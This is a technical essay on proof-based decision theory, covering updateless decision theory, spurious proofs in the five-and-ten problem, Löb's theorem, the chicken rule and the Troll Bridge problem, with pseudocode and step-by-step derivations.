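But nobody has a general method for drawing this graph. It requires recognising that two physical processes run the same algorithm, even if one of them uses another programming language or deliberately obscure code. Finding exact copies isn't enough. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate, but the graph leads to this answer only if it also includes the source of the randomness. It is also unclear how a change to one algorithm's output should affect algorithms that never refer to it, such as an opponent that relies on a rough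 model of the agent.

Proof search needs no graph, because U already determines how the outcome depends on everything inside it. Soares and Fallenstein give a version that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and returns the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome. Against an identical opponent, it starts with the outcome 3 and finds no proof for either action, since the two players always match. It then tries 2, finds a proof for cooperating, and cooperates. This version has no limit on proof length, so it needs a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best action, not build a practical program.

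The same search can range over policies. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, apply it to a blackmailer who has the agent's source code and can predict what it will do. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost both parties $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but releases it only when confident that the agent will pay. The agent's possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The search starts with 0. It finds no proof that paying leads to this outcome, since an agent with that policy gets blackmailed. It does find a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the blackmailer foresees the refusal and never releases the virus. The agent therefore refuses, and the search stops before trying −100.

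Proof search does worse than a graph when an agent uses it to evaluate another program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the other program always returns Low. PA proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves, vacuously, that returning Med leads to 3. If the search tries Med before High, it picks Med as the program's best action. A suitable graph gives the right answer, High, because setting the program's output to High yields 3. Slepnev warned in 2010 that his method explains only what an agent "could" do from its own standpoint, and that an agent would fail miserably if it reasoned about another agent this way.

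Soares and Fallenstein argue that the problem disappears when the search evaluates the program that runs it. If PA proved that this program does not take some action a, PA would also prove that a leads to the best outcome. The program would have to return either a, which would contradict PA's proof, or another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome, in which case it would get that outcome. So either the program gets the best outcome or PA doesn't rule out any of its actions.

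This guarantees only the best outcome for which PA has a proof, and there may be no proof of a definite outcome when chance is involved. If the source of chance is simple, one can write U to return an average, as in the program for counterfactual mugging. Against the 80% opponent, U would return 1.6 or 1.4. It is much less clear what to do when the uncertainty is about what another program will compute, especially if that program is itself searching for proofs about the agent.

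### Supposing the impossible

Many philosophers would object to this way of reasoning. Schwarz published one such objection, taken from his referee report on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Under their theory, an agent must suppose that a mathematical function has an output that it does not have, and Schwarz knows of no good model for such suppositions. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If the agent's supposition works the same way, then anything would be true if the theory recommended two-boxing. The opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz mentions the difference between mathematical truth and provability only to say that it won't help.

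Slepnev's agent doesn't accept everything that follows from the false supposition that it two-boxes, because it looks only for proofs of up to N symbols. To prove by contradiction that two-boxing leads to some absurd sum, it would first need a proof that it doesn't two-box. If S is consistent, it has no such proof short enough to leave room for the remaining lines. The only payoff the agent finds for two-boxing is therefore $1,000. Schwarz is right that the absurd conclusions follow, but their proofs are much too long to affect the agent's decision.

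His complaint about probabilities is harder to answer. An agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false, so its probabilities break the usual rules. Slepnev's agent avoids this problem only because it doesn't use probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein expect a similar problem for any version that maximises expected utility given that A()=a, because it would have to condition on an event of probability zero for every action it doesn't take.

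A commenter suggested a way to extend Slepnev's agent to worlds too complicated for definite proofs. The agent would look for proofs of "X and A()=a together imply U()=u", where X is an unproven assumption, and give more weight to utilities that rest on shorter assumptions. Slepnev replied that X could be "false". The scheme then fails, because "false" is a very short assumption that implies any utility.

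Schwarz also asks whether an agent that supposes a different output for one decision problem should hold its outputs for other problems fixed. If it doesn't, it might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. UDT 1.1 resolves this for problems in the same world program because it compares complete policies, so each supposition specifies the output for every input.

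Schwarz would prefer an agent to suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses a", which is possible because such agents could exist. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post had proposed a similar idea in formal terms. The reader's axioms say that any agent X that one-boxes receives 1,000,000 and any X that two-boxes receives 1,000, and the agent then does whatever the best X does. This creates no contradiction, but the axioms assume how the payoff depends on the agent, which is the hard part. Deriving them for the variant with the predictor B would require substituting X for the agent inside B as well, which means first finding the agent's copy there.

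Proof search doesn't explain what a counterpossible means. Suppose the agent finds proofs of "A()=1 implies U()=5" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". It returns 2 and receives 1,000. As one commenter pointed out, this doesn't show that the agent would have received 5 if it had returned 1, and it isn't clear what that claim would mean beyond that the search found a proof.

Some such claims may still be meaningful. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the unproven and widely doubted claim that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. People can work out how the encryption that protects the internet would fail if P equalled NP, and their reasoning would seem just as good after someone had proved that it doesn't. Yet in classical logic, every conclusion would then follow from P = NP. Soares and Fallenstein say it is not obvious that logical implication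 is the right tool for such reasoning. Slepnev's agent can do without a better tool only as long as its search reaches the genuine proof about the best action.

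## Proofs that lead the agent to the worse action

The standard example of a valid but misleading proof comes from the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that gets this wrong. In outline, with x and y ranging over 0, 5 and 10:

```
U():
    return 10 if A() == 10 else 5

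A():
    search at length for proofs in S of statements of the form
        "A()=5 implies U()=x, and A()=10 implies U()=y"
    if the search finds one with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

The agent takes the 10 unless it can prove that the 5 is better. If its search is long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the 5.

### Deriving the misleading proof

The derivation is simplest if the agent uses a halting oracle to check what S proves. Let P be the statement "A()=5 implies U()=5, and A()=10 implies U()=0".

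1. Suppose that S proves P. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the condition x > y holds and the agent returns 5.
2. U then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. Since A returns 5, "A()=10" is false, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
4. So if S proves P, then P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of A and U, so S can carry it out too. S therefore proves "□P implies P".
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
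6. The agent learns that S proves P and takes the $5.

Everything S has proved is true. S also proves "A()=10 implies U()=10", which follows directly from the code of U. This implication and the earlier one, that taking the 10 yields 0, together entail that the agent does not take the 10, which is true. The proof of the earlier implication is a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof of an implication that holds only because the agent does not take the action. More thinking won't help this agent, because nothing it could prove would contradict P.

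As in FairBot's game against its copy, step 4 works because the agent's code ensures that P is true if P is provable. Löb's theorem helps FairBot in that game, but here it costs the agent $5.

The same argument doesn't work for the mirror image of P, "A()=10 implies U()=10, and A()=5 implies U()=0". If it did, S would prove that the agent takes each of the two bills, which would make S inconsistent. Eigil Rischel raised this worry in the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an earlier forum version of the same material, and saw where the mirrored argument fails after another reader replied. The agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof that the 5 is better, and takes the 10 only if it finds no such proof. S can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

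### The assumption about search order

This agent does not treat its options equally. It takes the 5 if it finds a single proof in favour of doing so, and otherwise takes the 10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here. A fairer agent would look for a proof that either action is better than the other, then take the action it proved better.

For the fairer agent, step 1 no longer follows. Even if S proves P, the agent may first find the obvious proof that taking the 5 yields 5 and taking the 10 yields 10. In this simple world, an agent that checks short proofs first will find that proof first and take the 10. The derivation must therefore also assume that S can prove that if there is a spurious proof, the agent will find it before the genuine one.

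In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes an agent with a halting oracle and a fixed list of possible utilities for each action. The agent goes down each list, checking whether S proves that the action yields each utility, and records the first utility for which S proves this. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. In the worlds he considers, the payoff depends only on the action, and S can prove the true payoff of each action. Benson-Tilsen proves that for such worlds the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs, the first utility it checks for each action, and its tie-breaking rule.

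In a five-and-ten problem with possible utilities of 0, 5 and 10, the agent has one opening question about each action, so there are nine ways to choose the pair. If the agent takes the 10 when there is a tie, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that it takes the 5 for two of these pairs. In both, the opening question about the 10 is whether taking it yields 0. The opening question about the 5 is, in one pair, whether taking it yields 5 and, in the other, whether taking it yields 10.

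The reason is again Löb's theorem. If S proved that the agent does not take the 10, S would also prove that the 10 yields 0. The agent would then record 0 for the 10 and at least 5 for the 5, so it would not take the 10. S can verify this reasoning, so it proves that the agent does not take the 10. Now suppose the agent's first question about the 5 is also whether it yields 0. If S were inconsistent, the agent would record 0 for both actions and break the tie by taking the 10. S cannot rule out its own inconsistency, so the argument fails and the agent takes the 10. The oracle answers every question correctly in both cases, but the agent gets $5 less in the first because of the order of its questions.

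Slepnev's 2010 agent avoids this error if the genuine proof about the better action is within its length limit, because it keeps searching after it finds a first utility for an action. The agents that go wrong stop searching once they find a low utility for the 10.

### Slepnev's malicious proof searcher

Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs threaten UDT, and two other contributors asked for a formal example. Slepnev supplied one in 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His world program returns 5 if the agent returns 1, and 10 otherwise. The agent receives a candidate proof as input instead of searching for one. It checks whether the input is a valid proof that some action a is best, in the form "A returns a implies U()=u, and A does not return a implies U()≤u". If so, it returns a. Otherwise it decides what to do on its own.

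Slepnev's first attempt ran into a technical obstacle. The proof has to be about what A does when given that very proof, so it would have to contain its own text and more besides. He therefore added a program Q that generates the proof, and let the proof refer to itself as the output of Q. The statement to be proved, X, is then:

"A(Q())=1 implies U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 implies U()≤5"

Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. Suppose that X is provable. Q will find a proof, A will accept it and return 1, and U will return 5. That makes the first half of X true and the second half vacuously true. This reasoning from the code can be carried out in S, so S proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. The agent therefore returns 1 and receives 5, although the other action would yield 10.

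The construction directly controls which proof the agent receives first. Q may well find an easy proof that action 2 is best early on, but it skips that proof because it is not a proof of X. The agent therefore receives the spurious proof first, and S can verify this from Q's code.

Nesov pointed out in the comments that Q differs from an ordinary proof searcher only in ignoring the natural proofs, which he called "motivated skepticism", and that the agent acts on whatever Q finds. The spurious proof exists because the agent will act on it, so Q finds it instead of running forever.

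Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent can't rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, since valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions. For the same reason, Wei Dai's "mathematical intuition" module could be unsafe even if it never erred, and anyone who controlled which proofs reached the agent could steer it.

Q is malicious by design, so a commenter asked whether an honest search could also fail in a sufficiently hostile world. Suppose an agent goes through proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that identifies a best action. Could someone write U so that this agent always finds a particular spurious proof first? Slepnev didn't know. Another reader tried several times to build such a world. He abandoned one attempt because its U would have behaved the same way with any agent, and Slepnev found a counterexample to a step in his last. Nobody in the thread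 settled the question.

Slepnev was more worried about accidents. Suppose U performs a long computation before it pays out the 10. This lengthens the natural proof about action 2 but not the spurious proof for action 1, which relies on the agent never reaching the branch that pays 10. A designer might innocently have the agent start with the actions likely to have shorter proofs, and the agent could then find the spurious proof first. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about their fairer agent. If one replaces the world program with an equivalent one that is harder to predict, the shortest proof will bypass the complications and be spurious.

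### Why spurious proofs are hard to filter out

Checking the proofs more carefully doesn't help, since a spurious proof is valid and its conclusion is true. One can't recognise it by its results either. In a variant of the padded world, Slepnev lets the long computation end in a payoff of 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is now the better one, but the agent may still choose it because of the spurious proof. It then chooses correctly for a reason that would have led it to the worse action had the payoff been 10.

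A more promising idea is to reject any proof that uses facts about the agent's own code. All the spurious proofs above depend on such facts, whereas the obvious proof that taking the 10 yields 10 needs only the code of U. One of Slepnev's readers proposed a similar approach, which treats the agent's output as a variable and keeps its code out of the reasoning. This solves the five-and-ten problem, but it would also rule out the proof of "A()=B()" that the agent needs when a separate program B makes the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar shortcut for his own model but rejects it because he wants to understand agents that can use deduction to recognise copies of themselves.

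Proof length is also unreliable, as the padded world suggests. *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* offers a stranger case:

```
U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    else:
        return 5

A():
    return 1 if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10" else 2
```

Nearly everyone believes that PA is consistent, so action 1 seems to yield 10. Yet PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=0". Assume that A()=1. Then PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10", because the agent returns 1 only if such a proof exists. PA can also verify that it has this proof, so it proves A()=1 and therefore U()=10. Since U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, PA thereby proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so U returns 0.

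The agent finds no proof that action 1 yields 10, so it returns 2 and gets 5. The post argues that one should trust the intuition that 0 is not a real consequence of action 1. If that is right, one couldn't catch the misleading proof by its length or by looking for the step "the agent does not return 1". The proof takes only a few lines, and PA has no proof of the expected implication to compare it with. PA also cannot prove that the agent does not return 1, because it would first have to prove that some statement is unprovable, and hence that PA is consistent.

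An agent could instead check for contradictory proofs. If it proves both that taking the 10 yields 10 and that taking the 10 yields 0, at least one of the proofs is spurious. This check works when the agent can find both proofs, but in the dangerous cases the genuine proof is too long to find or doesn't exist.

### A bad search or a general warning?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* makes the most careful case for dismissing the problem. If the agent acts on the first proof that ranks its options, it can't prove that a proof of P would make it take the 5, because it can't prove that no rival proof comes earlier. If the agent instead looks only for P, the derivation works, but its designer has hard-coded it to look for one arbitrary statement, so it is not surprising that it does badly.

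This criticism of the derivation is largely right, and it agrees with Benson-Tilsen's analysis. However, the dilemma leaves out agents that do know enough about their search order. Benson-Tilsen's agent is an example, since it considers every possible utility for both actions and can still take the 5. The dilemma also leaves out the agent in *Embedded Agency*, which accepts any proof that favours the 5 rather than looking for P in particular.

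That agent has a different defect. According to *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, its rule amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the 5, take the 5". A proof that it takes the 5 would immediately give a proof of P, and the agent would act on it. The post compares this with someone choosing between a coffee and a fatal act who resolves to do the fatal act if they can prove that they will, and otherwise to have the coffee. By Löb's theorem, they can prove that they will do the fatal act, so they do it. The rule is obviously foolish in this example, but its flaw is much harder to spot in the original code.

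Demski defends the example by pointing to that difficulty. He told one sceptical reader that someone unfamiliar with spurious proofs could write such an agent by accident, and that people had seriously proposed something like it. When another asked where the bias towards the 5 came from, he replied that a more even-handed agent would still have to search in some order. People who build theorem provers usually think of the proofs as a fixed stock to search through, so they don't expect the search order to affect which theorems are true. But it can when the theorems are about what the searcher will do.

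This shows that the error is easy to make, not that it is inevitable. A commenter replying to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* likewise says that the breakdown is not at all inevitable. The commenter treats the five-and-ten problem as a test of what an agent's reasoning looks like in the world where it takes the 5. They say this question arises for any algorithm, but that one usually has to alter an algorithm before the test applies to it.

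*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) clarifies which agents have this problem. An agent that wants at least $7, and takes an action only when it has proved that the action yields that much, avoids it. If such a proof led the agent to take the $5, the proof's conclusion would be false. The problem arises when an agent compares actions, because it then relies on an implication about an action it won't take, and not taking the action makes that implication vacuously true.

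Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best available. Many would instead have a fallback option and leave it only if they could prove that something else is better. Fallenstein calls such an agent a "meliorizer" and shows that it can also be led to the worse action. If its fallback is the 10, it can prove that the 10 yields only 1 and switch to the 5. The agent in *Embedded Agency* has the same structure.

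Another of Demski's critics, Abe Dillon, saw the problem as another symptom of the brittleness of logic-based systems, which he said people had almost entirely abandoned for probabilistic ones in real-world work. But using probabilities doesn't necessarily solve the problem. An agent that is certain it won't take the 10 still has to condition on an event of probability zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path. It reasons that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would go wrong, so it keeps going left. Dillon thought this inference absurd, since nobody throws away a camera because a cosmic ray has turned one pixel white. He is right that a sensible agent wouldn't reason this way, but the rules of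 probability allow it.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* says that spurious proofs arise only because people have used the "if" of logic in place of the "if" in "what would happen if", and that the substitute's limits shouldn't be surprising. This diagnosis seems correct, but it leaves open what to use instead for an agent that must also recognise its copies by deduction.

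People somehow avoid this problem. Someone who knows that they will take the $10 may have absurd beliefs about taking the $5, for example that they would have to be blind to do it. Demski points out that these beliefs do no harm, because the person takes the $10 anyway. His agent, however, takes the $5, and its absurd beliefs about the $10 keep it from switching. Ian Televan, another reader, said that when he imagines choosing the worse option he is "selectively blind" to the fact that he never would. Demski agreed that many people share this intuition, and said that the hard part is formalising that blindness so that it reliably gives good results.

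## Keeping the agent's own action unprovable

When an agent takes the $5 because of a spurious proof, S can prove that the agent won't take the $10. In April 2011 Nesov found a way to prevent this: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." If S proves that the agent will not do a, the agent does a at once, which makes S's conclusion false. A sound S can therefore never prove that such an agent will avoid one of its actions. The instruction is known as the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses.

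### The three-step agent

In December 2011, Slepnev combined the rule with a halting oracle in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. His agent uses the oracle to find out what S proves, and works in three steps:

1. If S proves "A() is not a" for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If any action has no such proof, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found.

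Slepnev shows with two lemmas that this agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

**Lemma 1.** S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". Both follow from the code of U, whatever A does.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S proved another, such as "A()=1 implies U()=42". By Lemma 1, returning 1 would then make U() equal both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove that A() is not 1. Step 1 would make the agent return an action that S had ruled out, so S would have proved something false.

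For the same reason, step 1 never applies if S is sound. The agent goes on to step 2, finds utilities of 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, and returns 1. The order of its search makes no difference, because it can find only one utility for each action.

One reader asked why anyone needs such machinery when a program that always returns 1 also solves the problem. Slepnev answered that his agent works for many world programs. For example, the same proof covers the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the agent.

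### Where the proof needs soundness

Consistency alone would not be enough. Let S be the earlier example of a consistent but unsound system, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". Suppose the agent checks action 1 before action 2 in step 1.

S contains PA, so it also proves that S is inconsistent. If S were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including "A() is not 1", and the agent would return 1. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves "A()=1", and hence "A() is not 2". But S is in fact consistent, so it does not prove "A() is not 1". The agent gets the answer "no" about action 1 and "yes" about action 2, so it returns 2 and receives $1,000. It would have returned 2 whatever the payoffs were. This follows from a derivation in the comments on Slepnev's post.

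The agent does not need S to be fully sound. Slepnev showed that consistency is enough to protect the action the agent checks first. If S proved that the agent does not take this action, S would also prove that this proof exists, and from that and the agent's code it would prove that the agent does take the action, so S would be inconsistent. To protect the other of two actions, S must also remain consistent after adding the axiom that S is consistent. If S is PA, this means that PA+1 must be consistent.

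*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* relies on this weaker assumption. It replaces the program and its oracle with a formula of PA that refers to itself. If PA proves that the agent will take one action, the agent takes the other. If PA proves neither, the agent takes a particular action if PA proves that action is the best strategy, and otherwise takes the alternative. Such an agent cooperates with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Because the definition treats the two actions differently, the post checks that the result still holds when their roles are swapped. The original proof used Löb's theorem, but Slepnev pointed out that a simpler proof would work.

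S cannot prove Lemma 2 about its own agent, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. The chicken rule responds only to proofs in S, so a proof in another system does not trigger it. If S is PA, one can carry out the argument in ZFC, which proves that PA is sound, and the agent never consults ZFC. One commenter took the limit on S to mean that the argument undermines itself, since anyone who proves that A returns 1 has also proved that A does not return 2, but the rule makes A return 2 only if that proof is in S.

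### What the oracle adds

The length limit in Slepnev's 2010 agent only stops the agent's search from finding the proof of its own output. The new agent's choice depends on the oracle answering that S has no proof of some statement, and S cannot prove that it has no such proof. S therefore cannot prove "A()=1" with a proof of any length, which Slepnev describes as the oracle putting determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

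One can therefore add "A()=a" to a sound S for any available action a without creating a contradiction. Each action has its own consistent theory of what happens if the agent takes it, even though the agent will take only one. Nesov at first thought this solved a long-standing problem about counterfactuals. He soon found it less interesting, because one could get the same result by replacing A throughout the world with an equivalent program that can't be analyzed in S. But that requires finding every instance of A, which is the problem the theory was meant to solve.

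A reader doubted that the set-up made sense, because a halting oracle is defined only for ordinary programs, and A is a program that calls the oracle. Slepnev replied that A asks the oracle only about ordinary programs that search through the proofs of S. S needs very few assumptions about the oracle, perhaps only that it always gives the same answer to the same question.

### Optimal relative to S

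If S proves that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Slepnev considers this a satisfactory notion of optimality relative to S, and it has no arbitrary constant like the length limit N. It applies only when S proves a utility for every action, and he admits that it is easy to write a world program that makes the agent give up.

Slepnev hoped that the worlds in which the agent succeeds would roughly match the "fair" problems, whose payoffs depend only on what the agent returns, but he had no strong argument for this. A world that rewards a particular algorithm is unfair, and he thought such worlds make poor tests because someone can design one to punish any decision theory. A reader suggested a less contrived kind of unfairness, in which the agent's payoff is reduced by the time or energy it uses to decide. This is a serious gap for a theory about computation, and Slepnev had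 no solution to it at the time.

One reader proposed a more forgiving agent that gives a score of zero to any action without a proven positive utility. If at least one action has a proven positive utility, the agent returns the action with the highest score. The reader chose zero because, if no value is privileged, the possibilities average out to zero. Slepnev agreed that the variant would work, but was uncomfortable calling it optimal in a world where some actions have no provable utility. Such worlds often come from games between players in different positions, and he did not want to suggest he had a good solution for them.

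His caution seems right. Suppose S proves that one action yields 5 and proves nothing about another that yields 1,000. The variant takes the 5. Zero is also as arbitrary a choice as N was. Subtracting 10 from every payoff in U doesn't change which action is better, but it lowers the proven utility to −5, so the agent no longer has a positive utility to act on.

Step 3 also assumes that the agent can tell which of two utilities is higher. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that this may fail if utilities are real numbers, because there is no general way to decide whether two descriptions pick out the same real number. The post's alternative agent spends a fixed time t looking for proofs of "A()=a implies U() is at least u", where u is a fraction, and returns the action with the highest u. It needs neither an oracle nor the chicken rule. In Newcomb's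 problem, with a large enough t, it finds a proof that one-boxing yields at least 1,000,000. If S is sound, the agent's payoff must be at least the highest u it has proved, as with the 2010 agent, so it one-boxes.

The choice of t is again arbitrary. A commenter suggested narrowing each action's utility to an interval and acting once the intervals no longer overlap. But S might quickly prove that the agent does not one-box. It would then set the utility of one-boxing to exactly 0 and that of two-boxing to exactly 1,000, and the agent would two-box. The interval method therefore needs the chicken rule too.

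Another suggestion was to use a stronger oracle to find every provable lower bound at once. The agent would return the action with the highest bound, or an error message if there was none. Suppose PA proves that this agent returns an error. PA then proves that the agent takes none of its actions, so every lower bound for every action is vacuously provable. There is then no highest bound, so the agent returns an error. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent returns an error, and the agent does return one in every world.

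### Looking for a less drastic remedy

It is strange for an agent to take an action because it has proved that it won't, so several people looked for a milder rule. One reader proposed dropping step 1 and having the agent choose the action with the highest utility among those that S doesn't rule out. Nesov objected that if S proved "A()=a", the agent would do a for reasons unrelated to its consequences. It would be predicting its action from the laws of nature instead of deciding what to do.

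Another idea was to count an implication as "silly" if S's shortest proof of it was longer than a proof that its "if" part is false, or that its "then" part is true regardless. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this criterion by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Showing that an agent using the criterion behaves well would require relying on details of the order of proofs, which nobody knew how to discuss formally.

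The most natural remedy is to give the agent a small chance of acting at random. No action is then impossible, and one can compare the average payoffs given each action. The trouble is that the world may contain several copies of the agent. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem each call to A has a 2% chance of returning one of the two actions at random, so that it returns the unintended action 1% of the time. If the two calls randomise independently, the comparison comes out like this:

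| | Choice call returns 1 | Choice call returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A normally one-boxes | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| A normally two-boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in both rows, so the agent reasons like a causal decision theorist and two-boxes. If the two calls always randomise together, they still return the same number. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. But a programmer has to know where all the copies are to tie them to a single source of randomness, and the proof search was meant to let the agent discover this. Slepnev also thought it unrealistic for separate players in the Prisoner's Dilemma to randomise together.

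Benson-Tilsen found some evidence that one can't avoid the chicken rule. His agents, which record the first utility that S proves for each action, can get the same protection from their search order. For each action, the agent first asks whether S proves that it yields infinity, or the highest possible payoff if there is one. If S proved that the agent does not take some action, this absurd claim would be provable too. The agent would record infinity and take an action with that score, just as the chicken rule requires. Benson-Tilsen proves that when payoffs may be arbitrarily large, no other choice of opening questions guarantees the best outcome in every world he considers. (An agent written in provability logic gets a similar effect by trying the best outcomes first, so it needs no separate rule.)

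The theorem covers only a simple class of agents with an oracle for everything S proves. Benson-Tilsen himself calls the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He also says it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* illustrates the loss of self-knowledge with an agent in the five-and-ten problem that pictures the number it will choose immediately before choosing, and at no other time. Someone with a scan of its brain could then show that it will take the 5. If S could derive this from the scan, the chicken rule would make the agent take the 10 instead, and the scan would no longer show its choice. An agent that follows the rule therefore can't have a kind of evidence about itself that its observers might have.

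### When two agents check their actions in different orders

A LessWrong contributor raised a further problem in March 2013. Suppose two agents, A and B, play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both follow the three steps with PA as S, but in step 1 A checks cooperation first and B checks defection first. Neither agent ever uses the rule in practice, so the order should not matter.

The order in which the agents check their actions matters, because PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, each agent would take the first action it checked. A would cooperate, B would defect, and A would get 0. PA can prove only what would also hold in this case, so it cannot prove that A gets 2 for cooperating. The only utility it could prove for that action is 0. The same argument applies to B in the case where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, since each agent would then take the second action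 it checked. Neither agent can find a reason to cooperate, so they either defect or give up, although two identical copies would have earned 2 each.

Changing how the agents search for proofs about their own actions would not let PA prove anything that would be false if PA were inconsistent. What the agents would do if PA were inconsistent therefore limits what PA can prove about them, even though that case never arises. The objection undermines the claim that proof search lets an agent recognise others that reason as it does, since even the slightest difference in their code can prevent this. It doesn't show that the chicken rule leads a lone agent to choose badly in a simple world.

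### A version without an oracle

The rule also works, to a degree, in a program that one could run. *Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) arrived at the rule independently, and its author added a note after Nesov pointed out that the idea already existed. For each action a, the program goes through the proofs in PA in order of length. If it finds a proof that it does not take a, it returns a immediately. If it finds a proof of "A()=a implies U()=u", it records u, finishes checking the proofs of that length and goes on to the next action. Once it has a utility for every action, it returns the action with the highest.

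If PA proves a utility for each action, the program always halts, so it is enough to assume that PA is consistent. Suppose the shortest proof that assigns a utility to action *a* has *n* symbols. If PA had a proof of at most *n* symbols that the agent does not take *a*, the agent would find it and return *a*. PA could then prove, by tracing the run, that the agent does take *a*, so PA would be inconsistent.

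If PA is consistent, it therefore has no proof of that length that the agent avoids a. This excludes any spurious proof that first establishes that the agent won't take the action and then draws an arbitrary conclusion from it, but not a short spurious proof that works in some other way. If there were one, and the genuine proof was much longer, the agent would record the false utility and move on before it could notice the conflict. The post suggests searching a little further for proofs about the agent's own action, for instance up to n + 100. That strengthens the protection but adds another constant to choose.

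The post also offers a joking version for people. You consider each option in turn, but if you ever conclude that you would definitely not do something, you must do it at once. The post recommends listing acceptable options beforehand.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule keeps each action compatible with S. But in Newcomb's problem, S can prove that if the three-step agent two-boxes, then step 1 applies, which means S has proved that the agent will avoid one of its actions. So when the agent supposes that it two-boxes, it is supposing that S has proved something false. This is harmless in Newcomb's problem, where the payoff depends only on the agent's output, but it can do harm when the payoff depends on whether S has proved something false.

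*Troll Bridge* describes such a case and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also stay off the bridge and take a worse route through the stream. With PA as S, the world program is:

```
U():
    if A() == cross:
        return -10 if PA is inconsistent else 10
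    else:
        return 0
```

If PA is consistent, an agent that simply crosses gets 10. The three-step agent does not cross. Let Q be the statement "A()=cross implies U()=−10", and suppose the agent checks crossing first in step 1.

1. Suppose that PA proves Q and that the agent crosses. It did so either because of the chicken rule or because it found that crossing was at least as good as staying.
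2. If it compared utilities, it found 0 for staying, which follows from the code of U. (Had it found another utility for staying, PA would have proved that it does not stay, and step 1 would have made it stay.) It must then have found a proof that crossing yields 0 or more.
3. That proof and the proof of Q together show that the agent does not cross, so the chicken rule would already have applied.
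4. Either way, PA has proved that the agent does not cross, and the agent has crossed for that reason. PA can verify this and so proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
5. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

The agent finds that crossing yields −10 and staying yields 0, so it stays. PA has no proof that the agent stays, so the chicken rule has worked and the agent has not used the usual kind of spurious proof. It still becomes certain that a safe bridge would blow up if it crossed.

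A commenter, Stuart, objected that the argument depends heavily on the agent's code and can fail if the agent has a different default action. The post replies that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. One can also adapt the troll to punish whatever would count as a dumb reason for a given agent to cross.

### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

The agent's refusal to cross is defensible, because it acts on proven utilities and can't prove that the bridge is safe without proving that PA is consistent. *Troll Bridge* criticises the agent's reason for refusing. The agent is certain that crossing would end in disaster, when one would expect it to be unsure, and it reasons as though it could make PA inconsistent by walking across.

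The post compares this with the smoking lesion, a standard problem for evidential decision theory. A lesion makes people more likely to smoke and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Similarly, the proof-based agent treats crossing as evidence that its logic is broken.

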